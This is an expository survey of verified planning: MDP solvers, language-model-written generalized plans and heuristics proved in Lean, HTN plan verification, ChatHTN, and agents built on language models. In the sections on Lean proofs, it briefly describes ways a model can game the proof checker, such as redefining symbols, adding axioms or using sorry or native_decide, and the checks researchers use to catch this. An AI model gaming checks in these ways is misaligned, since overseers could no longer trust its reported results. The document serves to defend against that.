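In a Markov decision process, an action can lead to several states with known probabilities. A solver looks for a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, with the best expected result. Suppose the main road costs 1 per attempt but is blocked half the time, which sends the van back to the depot, while a side road costs 1.5 and is always open. A standard method, value iteration, starts with an estimate of zero for the remaining cost and improves it in rounds. In the first round, the estimate is 1 for the main road and 1.5 for the side road. The two are equal in the second round, and in the third the main road's estimate rises to 1.75, so the side road is better. A solver that stops after one round returns the wrong policy, and watching a single delivery would not reveal the mistake. Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues have published verified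 implementations of value iteration and policy iteration for processes small enough to list every state. Policy iteration repeatedly evaluates and improves a whole policy. In 2025, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz added a verified solver for factored processes, which describe states by variables as planning problems do. It implements Carlos Guestrin's approximate form of policy iteration.

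## Planning programs written by language models with proofs in Lean

The verified planners and solvers described so far work for any domain, and people wrote the programs and the proofs. In two projects from autumn 2026, a language model wrote planning software for one domain at a time and proved it correct in Lean.

Software for a single domain can be much simpler than a planner. In the delivery domain, a short program can go through the parcels and output "load, drive out, unload, drive back" for each one. Researchers call such a program a generalized plan if it produces a plan for every problem in the domain. The delivery program does not search, so it stays fast with thousands of parcels, but its users need some assurance that it works on problems nobody has tried.

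### A lift heuristic proved in Isabelle/HOL

*Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics* (Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa, 2022) tried to give such an assurance for Miconic, a domain in which a lift takes passengers to their destination floors. Its heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, gives each passenger a number and adds up the numbers.

| Passenger's stage | Number |
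|---|---|
| waiting, lift on another floor | 5 |
| waiting, lift on the same floor | 4 |
| aboard, lift not at the destination | 3 |
| aboard, lift at the destination | 2 |
| served | 1 |

They wanted to prove that whenever the goal is reachable but not yet reached, some action lowers the sum by at least one. A search can then follow the heuristic without backtracking. With *n* passengers, the sum starts at no more than 5*n* and can't fall below *n*, so 4*n* steps are enough. Pommerening, Corrêa and two other researchers had proved this by hand in 2019 for a heuristic that a program had learned from example problems. Abdulaziz and colleagues considered such proofs error-prone because they are long and may depend on every action in the domain.

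PDDL allows absurd problems, such as one in which a floor has boarded the lift. The researchers therefore added domain assumptions, for instance that the lift starts on exactly one floor and that every passenger has exactly one origin and one destination. They also listed ten invariants, which are properties that every action preserves. One is that a served passenger is not aboard.

Their central theorem, which took about 500 lines in Isabelle/HOL, shows that the sum falls if at least one passenger moves to a better stage and none moves back to a worse one. A person then had to choose a suitable action for each kind of state. For example, the lift should leave a floor only when nobody there needs to get on or off, because leaving earlier would move someone back a stage. Isabelle could then automatically check how the chosen action affected the stages.

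The result covered one domain, and Abdulaziz and colleagues had not yet proved the ten invariants, though they expected no great difficulty.

### Python programs that passed every test

Testing programs takes much less work than proving them correct. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write generalized plans in Python. The model first wrote a strategy in pseudocode and then turned it into a program. The validator VAL checked the program's plans on six small problems, and the model revised the program when a plan failed. The researchers then ran the finished programs on larger problems.

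The tests exposed many faulty programs. Even the best setup solved only 82% of the test problems on average over repeated runs. The most common failure was a plan with an action whose precondition did not hold. But with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, the best program solved every test problem in 14 of 17 domains.

Stein and colleagues then analysed the perfect programs by hand. They concluded that, as the test results had suggested, each one solves every problem, of any size, that the domain's generator (the script that creates benchmark problems) can produce. Most of the programs loop over the goals, so if the steps inside the loop handle every situation correctly, a larger problem only adds more rounds of the loop.

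However, the restriction to generated problems matters. The Ferry programs work for any number of cars and locations, provided that no car starts on the ferry and the goal does not mention the ferry's position. Every generated problem meets these conditions, so tests on generated problems could not show what happens when a problem breaks them.

### Turning a domain into a theorem

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the manual analysis with a proof in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the generalized plan and the proof about it can be written in the same language.

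An ordinary program, with no language model involved, translates the PDDL domain into Lean. Objects become natural numbers, and predicates become functions that return true or false. In the delivery domain, *parcel in van* becomes a function that returns true for every parcel in the van. A goal may leave some facts open, so its functions can also return "none". (The argument that this translation preserves the meaning of PDDL is on paper, not in Lean.)

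Each action becomes a precondition and a function that computes the next state. For a whole plan, ValidPlan requires each action's precondition to hold when that action is applied, and runPlan computes the final state. Because runPlan applies an action's effect even if the precondition fails, the van could unload a parcel it had never loaded, so a correct plan must also satisfy ValidPlan. In the HOL4 proofs, an action whose precondition fails does nothing.

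The user supplies domain constraints, which define the problems that the generalized plan has to solve. ValidInit restricts the initial state, and ValidGoal restricts the goal. The main example is Spanner, a domain in which a worker walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The constraints require, among other things, that

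- the path contains no loop,
- all nuts are loose at the start,
- there are at least as many spanners as nuts,
- the goal is for every nut to be tight.

The first of these concerns loops of any length. In Lean, one can define reachability from one location to another through one or more links, and then require that no location be reachable from itself.

Let solve(*s*, *g*) be the plan that the generalized plan returns for initial state *s* and goal *g*. The theorem to prove is that for all *s* and *g*,

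if ValidInit(*s*) and ValidGoal(*s*, *g*), then ValidPlan(solve(*s*, *g*), *s*) and the state runPlan(solve(*s*, *g*), *s*) satisfies *g*.

Stein and colleagues call this property completeness. It includes soundness for the same infinitely many problems, because the program has to return a correct plan for each one.

The delivery program shows how such a proof can work. Suppose the constraints require the van and all the parcels to start at the depot, and the goal is to have all the parcels at the house. The proof is by induction on the number of parcels still to deliver. With no parcels left, the plan is empty and the goal already holds. Otherwise, the first four actions deliver one parcel and bring the van back, which leaves the same situation with one parcel fewer.

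To join the rounds, the proof can use a lemma that the system generates for every domain: a plan made of two parts is valid from a state exactly when the first part is valid from that state and the second part is valid from the state the first produces. This is simpler than the HOL4 theorem about copied plans, which needed conditions to ensure that plans made for the same initial state do not interfere. The Lean proof instead treats each round as starting from the state left by the earlier rounds. But it applies to only one program, whereas the HOL4 theorem covers all problems and quotients that meet its conditions.

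### Writing and repairing the proof

Stein and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, the pseudocode from the earlier Python work instead of asking it to find strategies. They had checked the pseudocode and revised it where necessary. A program passed if Lean accepted it and VAL accepted its plans for six small problems. Ten of the thirteen programs passed at the first attempt and the other three after one revision.

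The model then received the theorem and automatically generated lemmas about what each action changes and leaves alone. The researchers also supplied invariants, such as that every nut is either tight or loose. The model had to prove that every action preserves these invariants, the step that was missing in 2022.

At first, the model wrote the whole proof at once. If Lean rejected it, the model received the error message and rewrote the proof, up to six times. This worked for seven domains. For the other six, the model replied that a complete proof was too complex to give in one response.

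For those six domains, the researchers switched to a method that builds the proof in pieces. The model writes a sketch that lists the lemmas it needs and may leave some unproven. The system adds the pieces one at a time, and when Lean rejects one, the model repairs that piece and keeps what Lean has already accepted. The proof counts only when it no longer depends on any unproven lemma. This method produced five more proofs.

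Language models sometimes get Lean code to compile without proving the intended theorem. A model could redefine a symbol so that the theorem means something easier to prove, add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or use a programming trick that bypasses the kernel. The system therefore rejects custom notation and macros, requires the theorem to appear exactly as given, and allows only Lean's standard axioms. It then rebuilds the complete code from scratch and runs Lean's standalone checker on it.

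### Twelve proofs and no new faults

The table shows five of the twelve domains for which the model found a proof, including the quickest and the slowest. "Responses" counts the model's attempts and repairs, and "pieces" counts the definitions, lemmas and theorems it wrote for the proof.

| Domain | Time for program | Time for proof | Responses for proof | Pieces in proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 36 s | 495 s | 3 | 9 |
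| Logistics | 157 s | 1,025 s | 3 | 46 |
| Miconic | 204 s | 1,302 s | 11 | 27 |
| Spanner | 214 s | 2,735 s | 36 | 46 |
| Rovers | 307 s | 2,914 s | 45 | 66 |

Proving took much longer than programming, but even Rovers needed less than an hour in total, and Miconic took 25 minutes. Unlike in 2022, nobody had to choose actions or guide the proof once the researchers had written the constraints and invariants.

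The domain without a proof was Transport, in which vehicles of limited capacity carry packages along roads. Stein and colleagues say only that the model could not produce one. The program might have a rare fault, the constraints might allow a problem with no solution (in which case no proof exists for any program), or the proof might be too hard for the model. The last explanation seems the most likely, since the program solved all the easy and medium Transport problems from the 2023 planning competition, and an earlier Python program for the domain had held up under analysis by hand.

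Stein and colleagues report no case where attempting a proof exposed a fault in a program that had passed the six small problems. In the HOL4 work on the quotient planner, by contrast, the proof revealed a false theorem. The difference may be partly because the HOL4 theorem covered every domain, whereas a generalized plan is a short program for one domain, and a few small problems may exercise most of its branches.

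The sample was also favourable, because the model started from strategies that the researchers had checked, and for every domain except Rovers they had already analysed a Python program by hand and found it correct. In most domains, the proofs therefore confirmed what the researchers already had good reason to believe. Rovers is the exception, since the best earlier Python program had solved only 60% of its test problems. Twelve programs are also too few to show that faults are rare. If one in five such programs were faulty, there would still be a 7% chance that all twelve were correct.

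### Optimal plans with LeanPlan

A generalized plan may return plans that are much longer than necessary, as when the van makes a separate trip for each parcel. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a planner that returns plans of minimum cost. The planner still searches, and the language model writes only the heuristic for each domain, together with a proof.

The search method is A\*, a standard algorithm from 1968. For each state it has reached, A\* adds the cost of getting there to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, then continues from the state with the lowest total. It returns a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. If the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost from a state on the lowest-cost route, A\* may set that state aside and return a higher-cost plan.

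Admissibility concerns every possible plan from every state, which makes it awkward to prove directly. Pereira and colleagues derive it from two properties that concern only one state or one action at a time. Let *h* be the heuristic and *c*(*a*) the cost of action *a*. Then

*h*(*s*) = 0 for every goal state *s*,

*h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′.

A heuristic with the first property is goal-aware, and one with the second is consistent. Now take any plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that passes through the states *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. Applying the second property to each action in turn gives

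*h*(*s*₀) ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + *h*(*s*₁) ≤ … ≤ *c*(*a*₁) + … + *c*(*a*ₙ) + *h*(*s*ₙ).

The last term is zero because *s*ₙ is a goal state, so the estimate at the start is at most the cost of this plan. The same holds for every other plan, including the one with the lowest cost.

### The Miconic heuristic on a small case

For Miconic, the language model wrote the heuristic

2|*W*| + |*R*| + |*F*|.

*W* is the set of passengers still waiting, and *R* is the set of passengers aboard. A waiting passenger needs two actions, getting on and getting off, while a passenger aboard only needs to get off. *F* is the set of floors the lift still has to visit, which consists of the destinations of all these passengers and the origins of those waiting, excluding the lift's current floor.

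Suppose the lift is on floor 1. Ann wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and Ben from floor 3 to floor 2. Every action costs 1, including a move between any two floors. The table follows a shortest plan.

| Action | Waiting | Aboard | Floors to visit | Heuristic | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | Ann, Ben | nobody | 2, 3 | 6 | 7 |
| move to 2 | Ann, Ben | nobody | 3 | 5 | 6 |
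| Ann gets on | Ben | Ann | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| move to 3 | Ben | Ann | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann gets off | Ben | nobody | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben gets on | nobody | Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| move to 2 | nobody | Ben | none | 1 | 1 |
| Ben gets off | nobody | nobody | none | 0 | 0 |

The first estimate is one too low, because the lift has to visit floor 2 twice and the heuristic counts only one visit. An estimate that is too low is allowed, but the 2022 heuristic gives 10 for the same initial state, which is too high for A\* to guarantee a cheapest plan.

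The table also shows why the heuristic is consistent. A move reaches at most one floor in *F*, so it lowers the value by at most one. When the lift moves from floor 2 to floor 3, the value stays the same because floor 2, Ben's destination, returns to *F*. A passenger getting on or off lowers the passenger terms by exactly one and leaves *F* unchanged, because this happens on the current floor, which *F* excludes.

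An easy mistake would be to count floors separately for each passenger. With one passenger, this heuristic would give the same values as the correct one. But if two passengers both travel from floor 2 to floor 3, its first estimate would be 8, although 6 actions are enough. The proof would fail at the lift's first move, which lowers the estimate by 2 at a cost of 1.

### Checking the agent's work

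The language model, again GPT-5.6 Sol, works as a coding agent that can edit files and run commands without a person's help. It receives the translated domain, a set of training problems and a library of shared proofs. Before it attempts a proof, it can run a command that searches the reachable states of a problem for a violation of either property. A single violation shows that no proof exists, so a quick search can prevent a long, futile proof attempt.

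Pereira and colleagues use a separate program to check the agent's work rather than accept its report of success. The program first searches the agent's files for four forbidden shortcuts. The Lean commands *sorry* and *admit* stand in for a missing proof, *native_decide* relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check, and a new axiom could assume whatever the agent was supposed to prove. The program then rebuilds everything and confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

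A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but useless, so correctness alone is not enough. With its heuristic, LeanPlan must also solve at least as many training problems as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that works on any domain, and examine fewer states in total on the training problems that both solve.

The search runs the same function that the proof covers, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified one. The proof does not have to cover every calculation. For example, the heuristic for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, looks up distances in tables. LeanPlan checks each finished table for the properties that the proof needs, rather than proving that the routine that fills the tables is correct. If a table fails the check, LeanPlan generally replaces it with zeros, which weakens the heuristic but keeps it admissible.

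The agent produced an accepted heuristic for all thirteen domains in the experiment. On average, each domain took about ten versions, 70 minutes and US$17.30. Ten domains came from the 2023 planning competition. The researchers wrote the other three and kept them unpublished until after the experiments, so the model could not have learned them from public data.

| Test problems | Solved by LeanPlan | Solved by Scorpion |
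|---|---|---|
| 900 from the 2023 competition | 281 | 221 |
| 270 from the new domains | 67 | 51 |

Much of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion comes from Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 problems and Scorpion solved 30. LeanPlan's heuristic for Spanner detects when the worker has walked past too many spanners and can no longer succeed. Without Spanner, the competition totals are 209 for LeanPlan and 191 for Scorpion. Scorpion solved more problems than LeanPlan in four of the ten competition domains, including Miconic.

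The comparison mainly shows the value of a specialised heuristic, since only LeanPlan had training problems and 70 minutes of preparation for each domain. To measure how much using verified software reduces performance, the researchers also ran both planners without a useful heuristic. LeanPlan solved 154 competition problems and Scorpion 157, and on problems that both solved, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long.

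The experiment also compared unverified planners with a verified one and found no disagreement. VAL accepted every plan, and the planners that solved a given problem all found plans of the same cost.

LeanPlan does not certify that a problem has no plan. Its heuristics return natural numbers, so they cannot return infinity for a state from which the goal is unreachable. They return 2^40 instead, about 1.1 trillion, and the search discards any state with an estimate that high. Admissibility guarantees only that no plan from a discarded state costs less than 2^40. With more than forty true-or-false variables, a shortest plan can in theory be longer than 2^40 steps. So if the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. A proved bound on plan length below 2^40 would remove this particular obstacle, but Pereira and colleagues do not combine their planner with such bounds.

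### A faulty benchmark problem

Like the proofs of generalized plans, LeanPlan's theorems hold only for problems that satisfy certain domain assumptions. LeanPlan turns these assumptions into tests that it runs before each search, and it refuses to use the heuristic if a problem fails one. For Miconic, for example, the lift must not start on two floors at once, and every passenger in the goal must have exactly one destination. (Pereira and colleagues call the collection of tests a certificate, but it is fixed for the whole domain, unlike the certificates that a planner outputs with an answer.)

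These tests revealed a fault in the competition's training problems. In Floortile, robots paint a grid of tiles and may move only onto clear tiles. The initial state of one problem listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile. A validator such as VAL would not reject a plan for doing this. After Pereira and colleagues reported the fault, the organisers corrected the file.

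The same tests rejected three of the 1,170 test problems, and LeanPlan counted them as unsolved. All three were in Cisterns, one of the new domains, where the task is to move water between connected tanks. Scorpion solved one of them, so the tests rejected at least one solvable problem.

### Who writes the constraints

Stein and colleagues wrote their domain constraints themselves from problem generators, example problems and the PDDL files. In LeanPlan, the coding agent chooses the assumptions and could make its proof easier by choosing ones that exclude difficult problems. The instructions forbid this, and the acceptance program rejects any heuristic whose tests refuse a training problem. An assumption that happens to hold in all the training problems can still pass. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training problems might have prevented the refusals in Cisterns.

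Constraints that are too loose do little harm to a generalized plan's guarantee. If the Spanner constraints allowed fewer spanners than nuts, some problems would have no solution and the theorem would be false. The model would waste time looking for a proof, but Lean would not accept one.

If the constraints are too narrow, the theorem is true but covers fewer problems than the user may have in mind. LeanPlan protects its users by rejecting problems that don't meet the constraints. The Spanner program that Stein and colleagues print has no such test, and its proof assumes a single path from shed to gate. Suppose the path forks, both branches lead to the gate, and the only spanner lies on one of them. The program takes whichever branch comes first in its list of objects. If that branch has no spanner, the worker arrives unable to tighten the nut, and the program returns a plan that leaves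 it loose, without any warning. The theorem is still true even though a solution exists, because the constraints exclude this problem.

The worst case is a set of constraints that no problem can satisfy. Suppose one constraint for the delivery domain requires the van to start at the depot, another mistakenly requires it to start at the house, and an invariant allows it to be in only one place at a time. No problem meets all three, so the theorem holds for every program, even one that always returns an empty plan, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

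Such vacuous theorems occur in practice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean theorems for testing language models, along with modified versions of those collections. Their automatic checks found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, including vacuous theorems, false statements with counterexamples and unsound axioms. Lean's kernel cannot detect a mismatch between a formal statement and what its author meant.

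For planning domains, showing that at least one real problem satisfies the constraints easily rules out the vacuous case. LeanPlan's rule that the tests must accept every training problem does this automatically. For a generalized plan, one could prove that the six small test problems satisfy ValidInit and ValidGoal. Checking whether the constraints are too narrow is harder, because someone must think of the problems the constraints exclude.

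## Hierarchical task networks: breaking tasks into subtasks

A generalized plan splits up every problem in its domain in one fixed way. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the domain's author lists alternative ways to break a task into subtasks, and the planner chooses among them. For example, the task of organising a trip can be broken into booking transport and booking lodging. A correct plan must be executable and also follow one of the listed breakdowns, so it is harder to check than a classical plan.

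### Organising a trip

An HTN domain has two kinds of task. A primitive task is an ordinary action. A compound task, such as "organise trip", cannot be executed directly. A method replaces a compound task with subtasks and can have its own precondition.

| Compound task | Method's precondition | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| organise trip | none | book transport and book lodging, in either order |
| book transport | none | pay, then confirm |
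| book lodging (hotel) | none | pay, then pay, then confirm |
| book lodging (friend) | a friend lives there | phone |

The hotel takes a deposit and a balance, hence the two payments.

The planner starts with a collection of tasks and applies methods until only actions remain. New subtasks inherit the ordering of the task they replace. If transport had to come before lodging, both transport actions would come before every lodging action. In this example the two tasks can go in any order, so the two transport actions and the three lodging actions can interleave in ten ways. A solution is a sequence that contains exactly the remaining actions, respects the ordering and satisfies each action's precondition at the point where that action is executed.

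In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) regard the separation of what to do from how to do it as the crucial feature of this kind of planning. A plan must still follow from the methods, which specify how tasks break into subtasks. For example, a sequence of actions that leaves a traveller with a ticket and a room is not a solution if no choice of methods produces it.

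### Why a checker has to search

A classical validator replays the plan and checks the final state. An HTN checker also has to find a decomposition that yields the plan, and the plan may not show which action belongs to which task.

In the plan pay, confirm, pay, pay, confirm, a checker that assigns the first payment to the hotel gets stuck at the next step, because the hotel needs a second payment before it can confirm and transport still needs its first. The checker has to go back and assign the first payment to transport, after which everything fits. This is trivial with two bookings, but the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of bookings, which may run into the hundreds.

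In *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved that verifying an HTN plan is NP-complete, even when the sequence of actions is given and the actions have no preconditions or effects, so probably no checker is fast in every case. Brand and colleagues showed that the problem is still NP-complete with no compound tasks and only two kinds of action, arranged in independent chains like the two bookings above.

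Checking a plan gets harder as the number of chains grows. For a fixed number *w* of chains and a plan of *n* actions, a checker only has to record how far each chain has progressed, which gives at most (*n* + 1)^*w* combinations. Brand and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind and show that, under standard assumptions, the exponent has to grow with *w*. If the actions have no ordering, the problem is easy again, because the checker only has to count them and replay the plan.

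### Checking totally ordered plans by parsing

If the initial tasks and the subtasks in each method all have a fixed order, the actions that carry out each task form an unbroken block of the plan. Checking the plan then amounts to parsing a sentence, with actions as words and methods as grammar rules. In *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, Lin, Behnke and colleagues adapt CYK, a standard parsing algorithm, to check plans this way.

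The algorithm needs methods with at most two subtasks, so it splits longer ones. The hotel method becomes "pay, then finish hotel booking", where "finish hotel booking" is a new task with the method "pay, then confirm". The algorithm then lists the tasks that can produce each block of consecutive actions in the plan, working from short blocks to long ones. If transport now has to come first, four of the ten blocks with at least two actions have at least one task listed.

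| Actions | Block | Tasks that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | pay, confirm | book transport; finish hotel booking |
| 4–5 | pay, confirm | book transport; finish hotel booking |
| 3–5 | pay, pay, confirm | book lodging |
| 1–5 | the whole plan | organise trip |

The algorithm keeps both possible readings of "pay, confirm" and uses whichever fits later. A method's precondition has to hold in the state just before the method's block starts. The algorithm can look up that state after replaying the plan once. The running time is proportional to the number of methods times *n*³.

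This count assumes a separate method for every combination of objects. Domain files use variables instead, so one short method may stand for exponentially many concrete ones. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) proved in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that checking a plan directly against such a file is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases need exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask. Both results hold even when the subtasks have a fixed order.

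### Plans that come with their decomposition

A planner can save the checker this search by outputting the methods it used. The decomposition then serves as a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, even for partially ordered tasks. The 2020 International Planning Competition required this output from its HTN planners. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the requirement causes technical trouble, because planners often rewrite the methods before they start and have to undo those changes in the output.

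To check a plan that comes without a decomposition, Höller and colleagues create a new planning problem that allows only the plan's actions, in their given order, and run an ordinary HTN planner on it. This method confirmed 10,896 of 10,963 totally ordered plans and, with a different planner, 1,065 of 1,077 partially ordered ones, so NP-completeness rarely prevented verification on these benchmarks.

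Höller and colleagues argue that this planner can be trusted more than the one that produced the plan because it outputs a decomposition, which a much simpler program can check. Its positive results are therefore better supported than its negative ones. When it finds no decomposition, there is nothing to check, and Höller and colleagues knew of no certificates of unsolvability for HTN planning.

Nearly all of their test plans were correct because they came from finished planners. The researchers intended to add plans from versions that the developers had not yet debugged. Such versions probably produced most of the 1,406 invalid plans among the 12,367 in Lin and colleagues' later collection. Their parser rejected all 1,406 and confirmed 99.6% of the valid ones within ten minutes each. When they deleted the method preconditions from the problems, 343 of the invalid plans became valid, so a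 checker that ignored method preconditions would have wrongly accepted them.

### A precondition that expires

In totally ordered problems, it is clear when a method's precondition has to hold, but partially ordered problems have two established answers. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) shows how these answers differ.

A robot has to ship an order and maintain its loading bay. The method for shipping breaks the task into loading and then dispatching the order, and requires the bay to be open. Maintenance consists of closing the bay and then reopening it. The two tasks have no order between them, and none of the four actions has a precondition.

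HDDL, the hierarchical extension of PDDL, treats a method's precondition as an extra action that comes before the method's subtasks. Other actions can come between this check and the subtasks, so the planner can check that the bay is open, close it, and then load and dispatch through the closed bay. By contrast, SHOP2, an influential HTN planner, requires the precondition to hold immediately before the method's first action. The table lists all six possible orders.

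| Order of actions | Solution in HDDL | Solution in SHOP2 |
|---|---|---|
| load, dispatch, close, reopen | yes | yes |
| load, close, dispatch, reopen | yes | yes |
| load, close, reopen, dispatch | yes | yes |
| close, load, dispatch, reopen | yes | **no** |
| close, load, reopen, dispatch | yes | **no** |
| close, reopen, load, dispatch | yes | yes |

The two planners implement different meanings of the same file, and neither has a bug. The same was true of the planners that disagreed about moving a car from the museum to the museum. In a larger version, Oates adds a third shipping action that can run at any time, and puts load and dispatch into a nested method with the same precondition. HDDL then allows all 30 orders, while SHOP2 allows only 19.

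Even SHOP2's rule allows the second row, in which the robot dispatches the order while the bay is closed, because it applies only to the first action. An author who wants the bay open for both actions should make this a precondition of both load and dispatch, and then the two systems agree. HDDL's designers have argued that method preconditions are usually just advice to guide the search, and if so, the difference matters little. But some authors use them as requirements. HDDL's designers chose the weaker rule partly because they saw no easy way to express the stronger one in a language without method preconditions.

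### A lock made of two facts

Oates's translation prevents other ordinary actions from running between the check before a method and the method's first action. It adds two facts, *free* and *lock*, exactly one of which is true at any time. The check requires *free* and replaces it with *lock*. The method's first action requires *lock* and restores *free*. All other ordinary actions require *free*, so none of them can run while *lock* is true.

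In the shipping example, once the check has run, close cannot run until load has restored *free*. If close runs first, the check fails until the bay reopens. This rules out the two bad orders in the table and leaves the other four.

A method's first subtask may itself be compound, so the translation creates a variant of each method for every subtask that could come first, and passes the release of the lock down to the action that finally starts the work. Inner methods check their preconditions while the lock is in place. Two facts are enough for any number of methods because no other method can run its opening check until *free* is true again, and its inner checks and releasing action must come after that check.

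Oates proved in Lean 4 that the translated problem has exactly the solutions that the first-action rule allows, once the extra checks are deleted. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help develop the proofs and write them in Lean. The machine-checked part covers the lock and both readings of preconditions. He proved only on paper that the first-action rule matches SHOP2's behaviour and that the translation grows at most quadratically.

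### ChatHTN: a language model fills the gaps

HTN planners depend on complete sets of methods, which take a lot of work to write. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) presents a planner that queries ChatGPT when its own methods are not enough. In the main example, a package has to travel by truck, then plane, then truck again, and the planner has no method for the flight. It sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available actions. A second prompt converts the reply into a list of actions, and ordinary HTN planning continues.

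The replies may be wrong, so ChatHTN gives every compound task an intended effect, which standard HTN planning does not do. It inserts a verifier task after the subtasks of each compound task. The verifier task is an action that changes nothing and has the intended effect as its precondition. If the package is not at the destination airport after the flight, the verifier task cannot run and the planner abandons that attempt.

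The planner is sound because it adds an action to the plan only if the action's precondition holds in the current state, and it returns a plan only after every task on its list is done, including the verifier tasks. So in any plan it returns, each compound task's effect held when that task ended. A bad reply from ChatGPT can waste time or prevent the planner from finding a plan, but it cannot cause the planner to return a plan that fails these checks.

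Muñoz-Avila and colleagues verify every compound task, including those that use handwritten methods, because they were surprised to find that even well-crafted methods could fail when combined with ChatGPT's decompositions.

The tests of ChatHTN used GPT-4 Turbo and one problem in each of three domains: logistics, a household robot, and search and rescue. Some tests removed a single method, and others removed all the methods for one task. Each allowed up to five attempts because ChatGPT's replies varied, and ChatHTN eventually found a plan every time. On one unsolvable problem per domain, it queried ChatGPT three or four times and correctly returned no plan. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends the planner to turn ChatGPT's decompositions into general methods that it can reuse for other instances of the same task.

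### What the verifier tasks leave open

ChatHTN's guarantee, like any planner's, depends on the actions' preconditions and effects describing the world correctly. It also has two limits of its own.

A task's effect has to hold only when that task ends. Suppose the user asks for two tasks in sequence, book transport and book lodging, but can't afford both. ChatGPT might decompose the second into cancelling the train for a refund and then paying the hotel. Both verifier tasks succeed, although the traveller ends up without a ticket. This plan is correct by the definition that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use. The HOL4 theorem about joining sub-plans has conditions that rule out such interference. In ChatHTN, the user can avoid it by asking for a single task, "organise trip", with both bookings as its effect, because the verifier task for the whole trip runs last.

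The other limit is that the verifier task does not enforce rules that exist only in the methods. Suppose a company's only method for booking transport is to get approval, pay and confirm, and no action's precondition mentions approval. If the manager is away, approval is impossible and a standard HTN planner returns no plan. ChatHTN queries ChatGPT whenever all its methods have failed, even if one was applicable, and ChatGPT might reply with just "pay, confirm". This plan books the ticket, so the verifier task succeeds, but it is not a solution in the standard sense because no method allows it. A rule that must always hold therefore belongs in the actions' preconditions or in the task's effect.

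### What a machine-checked proof would have to add

Apparently nobody has yet proved a hierarchical planner or plan checker correct in a proof assistant. Oates's Lean proof covers a translation between two kinds of HTN problem. The verified validators, including Abdulaziz and Koller's for actions with durations, do not support compound tasks, and neither does Abdulaziz and Kurz's verified planner.

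The easiest checker to build first would receive the decomposition along with the plan. It would confirm that each decomposition step uses an existing method, that the plan respects all inherited orderings, and that every method's precondition holds at the right moment. The remaining task is to replay the actions, which existing verified validators already do. Much of the new effort would go into definitions. For example, the two hotel payments are the same action but need separate identities, so every use of a method has to create new identities.

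Methods without subtasks have no first action, so they also need a rule for when to test their preconditions. Oates follows SHOP2 and gives these methods an action that does nothing. This choice affects which plans count as solutions.

A checker that must find the decomposition itself also needs a proof that it never rejects a valid plan. For totally ordered problems, such a proof could build on parsing theory. *Intrinsically Correct Algorithms and Recursive Coalgebras* (2025) contains a correctness theorem for the CYK parsing algorithm, but ordinary grammars have no states or method preconditions, so a proof for HTN plans would have to add them.

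A machine-checked proof would also have to correct the published description. Taken literally, Lin and colleagues' printed rule for splitting a method with subtasks *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ produces *t*₁, *t*₁, *t*₃. The line of their pseudocode that handles methods with a single action does not test the method's precondition. Both are probably errors in the text, not in their program, but a proof about the printed version would fail.

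For partially ordered problems, a checker could translate the question of whether a decomposition exists into a propositional formula, then use a verified program to check a SAT solver's proof that none exists. Unverified translations of this kind already exist.

ChatHTN's soundness would be easier to prove, because the proof could treat the language model as an arbitrary source of replies. The printed algorithm would still need a correction, because when no tasks remain it returns an empty plan instead of the actions it has collected. The proof would also have to show that the planner stops. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies could cause infinite loops. Their program avoids these by abandoning any combination of state and task it has already encountered, but the printed algorithm omits this step.

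## What proofs can cover in agents built on language models

ChatHTN plans with an ordinary planner and queries a language model only when none of the planner's methods apply. In most current agents, a language model instead chooses each step, a tool such as a command shell or a booking service carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. For larger jobs, an orchestrator splits the work into subtasks and hands them to subagents, which are further model instances with their own instructions and tools. Such an agent can finish a job without ever writing down a complete plan.

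### The ordinary code around the model

Much of an agent is still conventional software, and researchers could prove theorems about it as they have about planners.

| Part of the agent | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| scheduler | no subtask starts before those it depends on have finished | whether the list of dependencies is complete |
| plan checker | every accepted plan reaches the goal, according to a formal description of the tools | whether the description matches the real tools |
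| code that joins results | partial results combine safely if they meet certain conditions | whether the subagents' results meet them |

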